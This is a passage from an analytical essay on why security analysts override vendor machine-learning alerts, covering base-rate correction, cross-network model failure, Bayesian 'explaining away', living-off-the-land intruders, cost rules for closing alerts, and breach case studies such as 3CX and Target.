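Like the labels at the supercomputing center, these grades record analysts' conclusions. Freitas and Gharib treat them as ground truth, so if an analyst closed a real intrusion as expected activity, it counts as a benign positive.

### Newer figures

Researchers have published few comparable counts since. Recent work confirms that real incidents are rare but doesn't explain the other alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) covers about 30 million network alerts and 42 incidents, or about one incident per 700,000 alerts, at a SOC that monitored customers' networks over 390 days from June 2022. The study treats nearly all the other alerts as unnecessary work, whether the tool was wrong or the customer had a good reason for the activity. It also assumes that the SOC missed no incidents, based on the SOC's own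 account of its contact with customers.

Test datasets can't show how many alerts have a legitimate local cause, because a simulated company has users who log in but no undocumented scanner that a colleague set up and forgot. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 1,247 alerts from a recorded simulation. Of these, 225 (18%) belonged to the simulated attack, and the largest group of harmless alerts was 433 successful logins to a mail server.

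None of these studies gives a separate share for a vendor's learned endpoint detections, which are what the analyst with the 2 a.m. script has to judge. Microsoft's published shares combine detections from rules and learned models. Its training data link each customer's grade to the detectors that raised the alerts, so the company could probably calculate a separate share.

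## Why does a model trained on other organisations misjudge this one?

A vendor's model will misjudge some of the activity at any one customer. Intrusions may be much rarer there than in the training data, a difference that arithmetic can correct for. The customer's legitimate activity may also look different from other organisations', and more varied training data may help with that. Finally, the model may never receive the fact that would settle a case, such as a change ticket (the IT department's record of a planned change), and more training data won't supply it.

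### When intrusions are rarer than in the training data

Suppose the endpoint tool gives the 2 a.m. script a score of 0.9, which the vendor intends as the probability that the script is malicious. In the vendor's training data, 10% of the scripts were malicious. At our company, the share is 0.1%. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which is simplest in odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

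site odds = vendor odds × (site prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that a script is malicious before anyone looks at what it did. The vendor odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and the training prior odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9. Dividing 9 by one ninth gives a likelihood ratio of 81, which means that a malicious script is 81 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. The site prior odds are 1 to 999, so the site odds are 81 ÷ 999, or about 0.081, which is a probability of about 7.5%.

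So only about one in 13 scripts with a score of 0.9 would be malicious at our company, even though the model's scores are perfectly accurate on data like its training data. With the base rate of 0.02% from the earlier example of 100,000 scripts, only 1.6% would be malicious. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, gives the same correction for any number of classes.

The share of malicious examples in training data often reflects how people collected it. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, gathered recordings of programs run in commercial sandboxes, closed environments for running suspicious programs and watching what they do. About 74% of the programs in the training set from one sandbox were malware, because sandbox companies are more inclined to share reports on malware. Engineers may also balance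 the malicious and harmless examples on purpose. If a vendor had trained on equal numbers of each, a score of 0.9 would mean a less than 1% chance that a script at our company was malicious.

The correction doesn't change the order of the alerts, so it can't help an analyst decide which of two to believe. It does show where a sensible threshold would be, since the vendor's score must be above 0.991 for a script at our company to be more likely malicious than not.

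Analysts can rarely do this calculation in practice. Customers usually know neither the share of malicious examples in the vendor's training data nor their own rate of intrusions, and the vendor may already have made a correction. The formula also needs calibrated scores, meaning that in data like the training data, 90% of the items scored 0.9 are malicious. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that modern neural networks don't produce calibrated probabilities without further adjustment. A score of 94 out of 100 may therefore be useful only for ranking detections.

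The correction also assumes that malicious and harmless scripts each look the same at our company as in the training data, and that only their proportions differ. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) relies on the same assumption, which researchers call label shift. It is often reasonable in medicine, where a disease may cause much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common, but it is much less safe for scripts, because each IT department writes its own.

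### When legitimate activity looks different

Suppose the script scored 0.9 only because it opens no window, downloads a file and stops a service. In the vendor's data, 40.5% of malicious scripts and 0.5% of harmless ones do all three, which gives the ratio of 81. Our company deploys much of its software this way, so 5% of its harmless scripts match. At another company that rarely does, only 0.01% match.

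| | Vendor's training data | Our company | The other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts with the pattern | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Harmless scripts with the pattern | 0.5% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Likelihood ratio | 81 | 8.1 | 4,050 |
| Share of all scripts that are malicious | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability that a matching script is malicious | 90% | 0.8% | 80% |

The two companies have the same base rate and receive the same score, but the alert is almost certainly harmless at the first and probably an intrusion at the second. Correcting only for the base rate would have given a 7.5% chance of intrusion at both. An analyst who learned to close these alerts at the first company and did the same at the second would probably dismiss a real intrusion.

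A vendor model's idea of harmless behavior is a mixture of all the vendor's customers, and it may not fit any of them very well. In *Outside the Closed World*, which is mainly about anomaly detectors for network traffic, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many machine-learning intrusion detectors while network operators used so few. Part of their answer was that traffic varies enormously, even within one network. Another part was that sites set their own rules, so a university may permit activity that a company bans. A detector can notice that traffic is unusual without being able to tell whether the site objects to it.

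Local differences can also distort estimates of the base rate. Alexandari and colleagues describe a method by Saerens and others that estimates the new share of each class from unlabeled data, without retraining the model. The method assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class changes but the examples within each class look the same as in training. If our company's harmless deployment scripts look like the malicious scripts in the vendor's training data, the method will count the extra high scores as extra attacks and overestimate the base rate.

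### Tests on other networks

Researchers usually test this by training a model on recordings from one network and running it on recordings from another. Models tend to do very well on the network they were trained on and poorly on others. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was 95.08% accurate when trained and tested on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, and 99.79% accurate on TON_IoT. Its accuracy fell below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

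*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews similar experiments. In one, four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy on an enterprise dataset to chance level on three others. In another, on industrial device networks, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms fell by up to 30 percentage points.

These drops are probably larger than a commercial product would show at a new customer. Researchers generated UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT in laboratories, so a model trained on them may learn quirks of the recording instead of features of attacks. The researchers who tested four classifiers attributed the drops they saw to anomalies specific to each dataset. Vendors also train on many networks instead of one.

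Some cross-network tests don't show whether a detector misjudges normal activity in a new network. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti ran detectors on attacks recorded in other networks, and performance fell. They kept the harmless traffic the same, so the false positive rate could not change and the result concerns only unfamiliar attacks. Layeghy and Portmann objected to this design in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) and replaced the harmless traffic as well, which is closer to what happens when a vendor gains a customer.

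An even better design would withhold whole organisations from training. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) did this for a detector of phishing emails sent from hijacked employee accounts. The researchers tested it on later months than they had trained on, and also on randomly chosen organisations left out of training.

Models that sort alerts are rarely tested in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues found only one such test among the 87 core studies in their survey, and it was their own. They nevertheless report that models trained in one SOC consistently fail in others. To illustrate why, they describe a machine that is always harmless in the training data because it is the local scanner. A model that learns to classify that machine's characteristics as harmless could overlook a compromised machine elsewhere, so local differences can cause missed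 intrusions as well as false alarms.

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained two models at an Indonesian telecommunications operator and then ran them unchanged on 237,783 events from an Indonesian government health agency. Both models prioritise alerts that a SIEM has already raised. One, an isolation forest, gives high scores to alerts that are easy to separate from the rest, while the other, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct harmless alerts and gives high scores to alerts it reconstructs badly.

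The models were measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless alert, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The isolation forest fell from 0.71 at home to 0.47 at the agency, and the autoencoder fell from 0.77 to 0.47 (the paper also gives 0.715 as the autoencoder's home score). Among the 33,289 alerts that each model ranked highest at the agency, 61% and 63% were threats. Since 66% of all the agency's alerts were threats, picking alerts at random would have done slightly better.

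Differences in behavior explain at most part of this failure. The models used seven facts about each alert, and the agency's SIEM recorded different ones. Ghifiardi and Rachman had to substitute the agency's credibility rating for the direction of the traffic, and the agency's export contained no login information. The models had also depended heavily on a category that the operator's SIEM assigned to each alert, which agreed almost perfectly with the verdicts of the operator's analysts. Without that category, which did not exist at the agency, both models did worse than chance even at the operator.

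### From sandboxes to real computers

Kaya and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for endpoint tools, because their models classified programs by what they did while running. A commercial anti-malware company supplied about a million recordings of 26,000 programs, made on real Windows computers in over 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The company's earlier checks could not classify these programs as malicious or harmless, so they were harder than average. About 900 turned out to be malware. The researchers also collected sandbox recordings from the same period, and tested every model on programs that first appeared after those in its training set.

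One study compared models at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs. Models trained and tested on sandbox recordings detected about 95% of the malware. On real computers, those models detected about 17%, while models trained on recordings from real computers detected about 49%. Various improvements raised the two lower figures to 22% and 52%.

Some of the drop came from the harder malware. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the mix found on real computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though the test environment stayed the same. Much of the rest came from differences between the machines. Recordings of programs from the maker of the Opera browser differed by an average of 0.05 between sandbox runs and 0.69 between real computers, on a scale where 0 means identical.

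The models had also learned facts about the sandboxes. A file name connected with the music service Spotify appeared in recordings of 3% of the programs in one sandbox, apparently because of the software installed there, and all of those programs were malware. In the training data from real computers, none of the programs with that file name were malware. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) had warned years earlier that if the malicious examples come from a sandbox and the harmless ones from a company, a classifier may learn to tell the sandbox from the company.

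Harmless programs, like malicious ones, behaved differently on real computers than in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues tuned a filter to reject the least familiar 10% of recordings from a model's own sandbox. On real computers, the same filter rejected 53% of the malicious recordings and 39% of the harmless ones. Earlier work on how malware changes over time had found the shift mostly in the malware. A large shift in harmless behavior breaks the assumption behind the base-rate correction.

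The 17% should worry a company that buys a model trained only in sandboxes. Large vendors can collect recordings from their customers' computers, so 49% is the better comparison for them. Even 49% is not a product's detection rate, because the test covered only programs that had already passed the earlier checks. The data are from 2018, and the test set had only about 400 malicious programs. The researchers chose the best model settings using the test data, which if anything makes the results look better. They didn't separate the computers by organisation, so the study measures how much behavior varies between machines, but not how much of that variation comes from differences between organisations.

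### Facts that never reach the model

Even if a vendor's model accounted for our company's base rate and what our scripts normally look like, it could not distinguish two launches that leave the same record. Suppose the IT department launches the monthly script one Sunday, and on another Sunday an intruder who controls the deployment account launches it after replacing the file on the internal server. If the tool records the account, the hour and the commands but not the contents of the file, the model receives identical inputs and has to return identical scores.

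More training data would make the score a better estimate of an average. If 90% of all launches with a given record are malicious, 0.9 is the best possible score, and one in ten alerts on those launches will still be wrong. Doing better requires a fact outside the record, such as a change ticket or the contents of the file. A matching ticket is weaker evidence that a launch is harmless the more often an intruder's activity would also appear to match one.

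A detection tool can partly infer a machine's role from its past behavior. With a year of history, it could work out that a server scanning the network every week is probably a scanner. It couldn't do so on the scanner's first day, when the only evidence might be a ticket or a colleague's memory. A company can sometimes give the tool this information, for example by connecting it to the ticketing system, but only if somebody wrote it down. Nobody had done so for several of the scanners at the supercomputing center.

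Newer systems gather many more inputs before they raise an alert. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes one that uses a large language model to investigate incidents in Microsoft Defender. It lists possible explanations, including benign administrative behavior, and searches for evidence for and against each. Its listed inputs are alerts, activity records, measures of how unusual the behavior is for that user or device, and threat intelligence, but not change tickets or maintenance calendars.

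Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. This is far better than the one in fifty in the earlier example, partly because the system investigates only incidents that Microsoft has already prioritised, which raises the base rate. Freitas and Gharib reviewed the false positives by hand and attributed most of them to ambiguous records, unclear customer feedback, and legitimate administrative work that resembled an attack, but they don't say how many each caused. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the system, and customers chose which alerts to grade. Still, administrative work remained a main source of error even though the system had considered it as an explanation.

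### What the vendor can see that one site cannot

An organisation can learn a great deal about its own harmless activity, but it has too few attacks to learn much about them. Even the supercomputing center had only 11 successful attacks in more than four years. A vendor collects examples of attacks from all its customers, so it is much better placed to fill in the row for malicious scripts in the table above, while the company is better placed to fill in the row for harmless ones. According to the review of cross-network experiments, Apruzzese and colleagues also found a benefit in combining data, since adding attacks from other networks can widen what a detector recognises without extra labeling.

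Vendors can also check how common a file is worldwide, which an analyst who sees only one network cannot do. If a program is labelled as a popular browser but no other customer has that exact file, it deserves suspicion. Rarity is much weaker evidence against a script that the company wrote itself, because such a script should be rare everywhere else. In that case the analyst can explain why the file is rare, provided that it really is the one the company wrote.

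A program's sudden appearance in many places is also a warning sign, but a modest one, because ordinary software updates arrive everywhere at once too. In the recordings that Kaya and colleagues used, 67% of the runs of an average malicious program happened within 24 hours of its first appearance on any computer, compared with 52% for harmless programs. The sign is more serious if the program then does something that no previous version did. When an intruder tampers with a supplier's product, as happened to the phone software 3CX in 2023, a vendor may see the same odd behavior at many customers while each customer sees a familiar program.

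Some systems also spread reputation between things that occur together. An unknown file's reputation gets worse if it often appears on machines with known malware, or comes from an address that has delivered malware before. Freitas and Gharib's *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) lists earlier industry systems of this kind (Polonium, Mastino and AESOP) and presents Microsoft's own, TITAN, which links files, addresses and other items from across its customers. The investigation system of 2026 uses TITAN's reputations to strengthen or weaken other evidence, not as verdicts. That seems sensible, since a legitimate administration tool that intruders also use could get a bad reputation even at companies that use it properly.

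Seeing data from many organisations also helps a vendor find its own mistakes. In the endpoint test data, almost all the harmless programs from Microsoft were routine patches for its Defender antivirus product. The model gave their recordings an average score of 37%, nearly two and a half times the average for harmless recordings, apparently because the patches make sensitive changes to the computer. Analysts at thousands of companies could each work out that the alert was only a Defender patch, but the explanation is the same everywhere, so the vendor can correct the model once for all of them. The vendor is also more likely than any single analyst to notice if a file merely imitates the patch.

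The vendor's view also has gaps. The malicious programs that Kaya and colleagues studied ran on customers' computers while the anti-malware company still didn't know what they were, even though it was receiving recordings from over 100 countries. A worldwide reputation may only become available days after the alert, and it can't exist for an attack built for one target. It's also not much use for the internal server in our example, since many organisations use the same private network addresses for different machines.

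However, local knowledge may not justify overriding a score that does rest on what the vendor has seen elsewhere. The monthly schedule would not explain why a file had just turned up in intrusions at three other customers, but an analyst may still close the alert if it doesn't mention those intrusions.

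## When does a local explanation make an intrusion less likely?

A local explanation offers a second possible cause for an alert. A script flagged at 2 a.m. may look like an intruder's work until the analyst learns that IT was updating that machine at that hour. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), calls this pattern "explaining away". When one possible cause of an effect turns out to have occurred, the others usually become less likely. In an example from Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks*, wet pavement makes rain more likely, but learning that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely again.

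*Probabilistic Reasoning*, a textbook chapter, credits Pearl with the example of a burglary alarm that also responds to minor earthquakes. Suppose a burglary happens on one day in 1,000 and an earthquake on two in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 94% of days with only a burglary, 29% of days with only an earthquake, 95% of days with both, and 0.1% of days with neither. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to 37%. If the owner then hears that there has been an earthquake, it drops to 0.3%.

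The probability of a burglary stays above 0.1% because this alarm misses most earthquakes, so its sounding still counts slightly in favor of a burglar. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, point out that a known cause returns the others to their starting probability only if it always produces the effect. So even a perfect explanation only cancels the evidence from the alert. If someone stole the deployment account's password yesterday, an intrusion was already likely before the alert, and an update schedule that explains the alert leaves it just as likely.

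The owner also has to learn that an earthquake happened today, because the 37% already accounts for Los Angeles having earthquakes. Similarly, "IT runs that script every month" is information a vendor's model lacks, but it explains an alert only to the extent that it makes it likely that IT ran the script on this machine tonight. That is nearly certain if the alert comes on the scheduled Sunday, but a guess if it comes on a Tuesday.

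### Whether the explanation covers the whole alert

If the analyst knows that the script ran, the odds of an intrusion are:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (chance of the alert if the script and an intruder are both active ÷ chance of the alert if only the script is)

Suppose the odds that an intruder is active on this machine tonight are 1 to 10,000, and that an intruder sets off the alert 95% of the time. If the monthly script sets off the alert on every run, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 10,000. If the script sets it off only once in 100 runs, the fraction is about 95 and the odds rise to about 1 to 105. The analyst is right in both cases that IT ran the script tonight, but an intrusion is about 95 times more likely in the second.

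The second case is an alert that includes something the script doesn't normally do, such as downloading from an unfamiliar address outside the company. An analyst who recognises three of the alert's four details may close it, even though the unfamiliar detail is the important one.

An alert may also be odd because it is new. If the tool flagged the script in the twelfth month but not in the first eleven, the script alone probably doesn't produce the alert. The vendor may have changed its model or IT may have changed the script, and either would be a harmless reason. The schedule can't be the reason, because it was the same in all twelve months.

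### When the two causes come together

Explaining away also assumes that the causes are independent before anyone sees the effect. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, use the example of an unusually good crop, which could be due to good weather or an efficient fertilizer. The weather doesn't affect whether the farmer used the fertilizer, so news of good weather makes the fertilizer a less likely reason. But an intruder may choose when to act based on what the company is doing, so an intrusion and its local explanation may not be independent.

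Cruz and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary types of mosquito that carry the same fever. Normally, a patient who learns that one type bit them can worry less about the other. If the two types rarely bite but almost always bite together, the same news should make the patient worry more. For the 2 a.m. script, suppose an intruder is active on a given machine on one ordinary night in 10,000 but on one maintenance night in 500, because intruders who have watched the company prefer the busy nights. Even if the update completely explains the alert, the chance of an intruder is 1 in 500, which is 20 times the chance on an ordinary night.

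An intruder may bring about the supposedly legitimate cause. Suppose the analyst confirms that the company's deployment system launched the script. That could be true because an intruder controls the system or because someone in IT decided to launch the script, and the system's log may not show which. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes the general result that confirming one cause can increase belief in another.

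Druzdzel and Henrion show that, once an effect has been observed, learning of one cause can make another more likely, even if the two are independent. One cause explains away the other, making it less likely, if the chance of the effect with both causes, multiplied by its chance with neither, is smaller than the product of its chances with each cause alone. Their example has a third cause, and the other two explain each other away for anyone who knows whether it is present. For someone who doesn't know, and thinks it equally likely to be present or absent, the effect follows 99% of the time with both of the other causes, 50% with either one alone and 30% with neither. Since 0.99 × 0.30 is about 0.30 and 0.50 × 0.50 is only 0.25, learning of one of these causes makes the other more likely.

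They also prove that this reversal cannot happen when each cause can set off the effect separately, without strengthening or weakening the others. A signature that fires on a single behavior is probably close to that case. A learned classifier may score combinations of behavior, so a familiar script and a small change to it could together raise an alert that neither would raise alone. In that case, an analyst who recognises the script should be more suspicious of the change.

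Cruz and colleagues report that people in experiments on such problems tend to explain away less than the calculated amount. Their own participants answered questions about the mosquitoes online and were given the probabilities. An analyst has to guess the probabilities while other alerts wait, so the result is weak evidence that analysts are too cautious.

### Ten thousand alerts

An analyst rarely knows for certain that IT launched a script. The analyst usually sees only signs of a sanctioned script, such as the deployment account, the usual hour and a familiar name. How much these signs lower the probability of an intrusion depends on how often an intruder's activity has them too.

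Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are intrusions and 9,980 are benign. Of the benign alerts, 9,000 have the marks. The table shows what happens if the SOC closes every marked alert and reads the rest.

| Share of intrusions with the marks | Marked alerts (closed) | Intrusions missed | Unmarked alerts (read) | Intrusions found | Likelihood ratio of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
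| 5% | 9,001 | 1 | 999 | 19 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 9,010 | 10 | 990 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 9,018 | 18 | 982 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 9,020 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 1.1 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of intrusions that have the marks divided by the share of benign alerts that have them. The benign share is 9,000 out of 9,980, or 90.2%. Multiplying the odds of an intrusion by this ratio gives the new odds. In the first row, the odds fall from 20 to 9,980 to 1 to 9,000, so the marks are strong evidence against an intrusion. In the third row, marked and unmarked alerts are equally likely to be intrusions, about one in 500, so the marks are not evidence either way. The SOC then misses 18 of the 20 intrusions while reading almost the same number of alerts as in the first row.

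In the last row, the marks make an intrusion slightly more likely, because every intruder has them and some legitimate activity does not. The 980 alerts that the SOC reads lack the marks, so they couldn't be intrusions.

The same calculation applies to the vendor model's score of 0.9, which meant a 7.5% chance of an intrusion after correction for our company's base rate. The marks reduce that chance to about 0.45% if their likelihood ratio is 0.055, and leave it at 7.5% if the ratio is 1.0. This assumes that the score doesn't already reflect the marks, and that the marks are as common among harmless scripts with that score as among benign alerts generally.

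Analysts who list many reasons for closing an alert may have only one independent reason. If the account, the hour and the script's name each had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and were independent, their combined ratio would be 0.001. But an intruder who takes over the deployment system may acquire all three at once, and then the combined ratio stays close to 0.1.

Analysts can't easily tell which row of the table applies to them. They have thousands of benign alerts from which to estimate how often benign activity bears the marks, but too few intrusions to make the same estimate for attacks. Even if none of the 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing center had borne the marks of some legitimate activity, the true rate could still be 20%, because at that rate a set of 11 attacks would include no marked ones about one time in twelve.

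The SOC can't tell from its analysts' record what share of intrusions bear the marks either, because an analyst who closes every marked alert is right at least 99.8% of the time whether that share is 5% or 90%. In the 90% case, the SOC knows about two intrusions, both found among the unmarked alerts. From these it would conclude that intrusions never bear the marks, and it would probably become more confident about closing marked alerts.

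### Why skilled intruders bear the marks

An intruder who uses the organisation's own tools, a method called living off the land (LOTL), can produce activity with many of the marks of legitimate work without imitating anything. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, gives advice on the method. The agencies had seen intruders working for the Chinese and Russian states use it to stay inside organisations that run critical infrastructure.

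Intruders who live off the land use the same genuine programs that IT staff rely on. These have the expected file fingerprints and valid digital signatures, which CISA says can mislead defenders into thinking the programs are safe whoever runs them. The flagged program is genuine in close to 100% of these intrusions, so an analyst who confirms that it really is Microsoft's own learns very little about who started it.

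The guidance's warning also covers commercial tools for managing computers, including those for remote support, patching and configuration, such as the deployment system behind our 2 a.m. script. CISA says automated accounts also attract intruders because they often have more rights than they need and don't use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

Such tools also produce benign activity that can hide an intrusion. According to CISA, automated accounts and vulnerability scanners perform so many privileged, suspicious-looking actions that they overwhelm analysts with log entries unless someone sorts them. Without that sorting, an intruder's few commands are hard to spot among thousands of unexplained ones.

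CISA's red teams, which attack networks with permission to test them, frequently use publicly known techniques for living off the land, and the defenders rarely detect them. This is good evidence that skilled intruders can look ordinary, but it doesn't measure how often intruders copy ordinary activity, because CISA gives no count. Some of the failures also involved no alert for an analyst to override, perhaps because a vendor assumed that a built-in program was safe or because administrators asked for settings that stopped the tool from interfering with their work.

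The guidance is also about a particular kind of intruder. A criminal who sends the same malware to thousands of companies has little reason to learn one company's maintenance hours. Suppose 10 of the 20 intruders are careless and bear the marks 5% of the time, while the other 10 are skilled and bear them 90% of the time. On average, 9.5 of the 20 will bear the marks, for a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. The marks then roughly halve the odds of an intrusion, but 9 of the 9.5 intrusions that the SOC misses are the work of skilled intruders, who are likely to do the most damage.

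An organisation can lower the copying rate by making the marks narrower. CISA recommends that automated accounts have predictable limits on the time of day, the machines they work from and to, and the accounts they can affect. An intruder who uses the same program matches its name and signature, but lacks one of the marks if they run it from the wrong machine. Suppose stricter marks fit 8,000 benign alerts instead of 9,000, and 10% of intrusions instead of 90%. The SOC then reads 1,998 alerts instead of 982 and finds 18 intrusions instead of 2, which is about 64 extra alerts for each extra intrusion. The limits help less against someone who controls the deployment system, since they can work from the right machine at the right hour.

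### When closing the alert is worth the risk

The analyst still has to decide whether a small chance of an intrusion is small enough. A simple rule from decision theory is to close the alert when

probability of an intrusion × expected loss from missing it < cost of looking

Suppose properly investigating an alert takes 15 minutes and costs $25. Missing an intrusion costs $50,000 on an ordinary laptop and $500,000 on a server that holds customer records. Closing an alert without investigating makes sense on the laptop if the chance of an intrusion is below 1 in 2,000, and on the server only if it is below 1 in 20,000.

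In the first row of the table, a marked alert has a 1 in 9,001 chance of being an intrusion. The expected loss from closing it is about $6 on the laptop, so the analyst should close it. On the server the expected loss is about $56, so the analyst should investigate, even though the local explanation makes an intrusion about one eighteenth as likely as before. If 90% of intrusions have the marks, the expected losses are about $100 and $1,000, and the analyst should close neither alert.

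The expected loss is the extra damage from closing this alert. It is smaller if a later alert would probably reveal the same intrusion in time, and larger if this is likely to be the only warning. It also depends on the intruder. If the marks mostly filter out careless intruders, the intrusions left among the marked alerts are worse than average, so using an average loss makes closing those alerts look safer than it is. The rule also assumes that checking the alert would reveal an intrusion. If a 15-minute check would find only half of intrusions, the check is worth half as much.

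Besides the analyst's wages, investigating an alert takes time away from other alerts. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 9,001 marked alerts would take 2,250 hours, which is more than most people work in a year. The junior analysts whom Sundaramurthy and colleagues described had about three minutes per event. A SOC with a full queue might reasonably give more weight to the time an investigation takes, but closing an alert for that reason is a staffing decision and doesn't make an intrusion any less likely.

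Cheaper checks also change which alerts are worth checking. At the same hourly rate, a two-minute check costs about $3.30. If it worked as well as the longer look, even the laptop alert, with its expected loss of about $6, would be worth checking. Good explanations and quick checks partly substitute for each other, since a SOC that can look up the relevant facts in seconds has less need to close alerts based on the marks.

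An exception applies the rule to all future alerts at once. Reading all 9,001 marked alerts at $25 each would cost about $225,000 and find one intrusion, so an exception makes sense for the laptops but not for the servers. That calculation also depends on the copying rate staying at 5%. An intruder who learns that nobody reads alerts with certain marks has a strong reason to acquire those marks. CISA's red teams have found companies that created overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a program for running commands on other machines, because their administrators used it regularly.

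### Meehl's broken leg

The cost rule doesn't settle whether a person should set these probabilities at all. Psychologists have debated a similar question since Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, which compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of simple formulas. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies in many fields found the clinicians' informal methods more accurate.

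A local explanation moves an alert from a broad group, such as all flagged scripts, to a narrower one, such as flagged scripts from IT's account on maintenance nights. The narrower group has its own rate of intrusions, even if nobody has measured it. An analyst therefore doesn't need to claim that a vendor's false positive rate has nothing to do with this particular alert, though some might. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued similarly that if 80% of a group of delinquents reoffend, it doesn't follow that any one of them has an 80% chance of doing so, because each has his own history.

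Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema this week. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him from going and is too rare for the formula to include.

In the studies that Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), clinicians who could see the formula's prediction and overrule it did worse than the formula alone. If they were good at spotting broken legs, they should have done better. They saw too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumbered the right ones. The paper said that clinicians who overruled the formula less often might gain an advantage, but that researchers had not studied this adequately.

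"IT runs that script every month" is a poor example of a broken leg. A man with a broken leg almost never goes to the cinema, but an intruder who controls the deployment account can easily run a script on a maintenance night. The explanation also applies to thousands of alerts, so a SOC could count it and include it in a formula instead of relying on each analyst to remember it. The furniture called a drop table is a better example, because no vendor would build a model around it and an analyst can confirm it by reading the message.

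In the clinical studies, researchers had usually fitted their formulas to people much like those whose behavior they wanted to predict, whereas a vendor fits its model to other organizations. A SOC analyst who overrides 98% of the vendor's alerts therefore isn't necessarily seeing too many exceptions.

It would be fairer to compare the analyst with a formula that already includes the local base rate and the likelihood ratios of the common marks. In the first row of the table, that formula would put the marked alerts at 1 in 9,001 and the unmarked ones at about 1 in 53. Under the cost rule, the analyst should read every unmarked alert, even on a laptop, unless some further fact is decisive enough to outweigh those odds. A broken leg would matter for these unmarked alerts, but an analyst who sees too many broken legs would also do the most harm here, because 19 of the 20 intrusions are among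 them.

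## What do investigated breaches show about local explanations?

A SOC can't learn from its own records how often intrusions look like legitimate work, because it sees few intrusions and tends to close the alerts from those that do. After a serious breach, however, investigators usually go back through the logs to work out which alerts the intruder caused and how staff responded.

News reports about breaches often describe "missed alerts", which can mean either that someone read the alert and judged it harmless for a reason that was wrong, or that nobody read it. Only the first failure tests local knowledge, and it isn't always clear from published accounts which one happened. In five of the six cases below, staff did not act in time.

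| Case | What raised the alarm | Reason for not acting | Fact against the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX, 2023 | Endpoint tools flagged a phone application for injecting code into another program | Customers trusted a signed update, and the supplier got a clean virus scan | The application was downloading files from a site for sharing code |
| Neiman Marcus, 2013 | An endpoint tool logged suspicious behavior on cash registers | The company cited a familiar-looking name and a very long log | The file was not the payment program |
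| Target, 2013 | A malware detector raised alerts, which one team passed to another | Staff saw no need for immediate follow-up | A second tool had flagged the same server |
| Triton, June 2017 | A safety controller at a chemical plant stopped working | Staff took it for an equipment fault | The manufacturer found no fault |
| SingHealth, 2018 | Administrators noticed attempts to get into a patient database | A manager wanted proof that an attack had succeeded | The attempts continued for two weeks |
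| US State Department, 2023 | The department's own rule flagged access to mailboxes | None, because staff investigated | |

### The signed update from 3CX

3CX sells internet phone software and claims more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023 it distributed versions of its desktop application that contained malicious code. Antivirus vendors detected the activity as early as 22 March, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. The endpoint security vendor SentinelOne saw a spike in detections that day, and its product automatically blocked the program for about a week, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. On 29 March another vendor, CrowdStrike, publicly reported the attack and linked it to a North Korean group.

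On 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting the alerts. SentinelOne's product had reported shellcode, a small piece of machine code that attackers typically run directly in memory, and the injection of code into another program. Other customers had the same alerts. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, describes customers writing exceptions because they assumed that a signed application from a trusted manufacturer had set off a false alarm.

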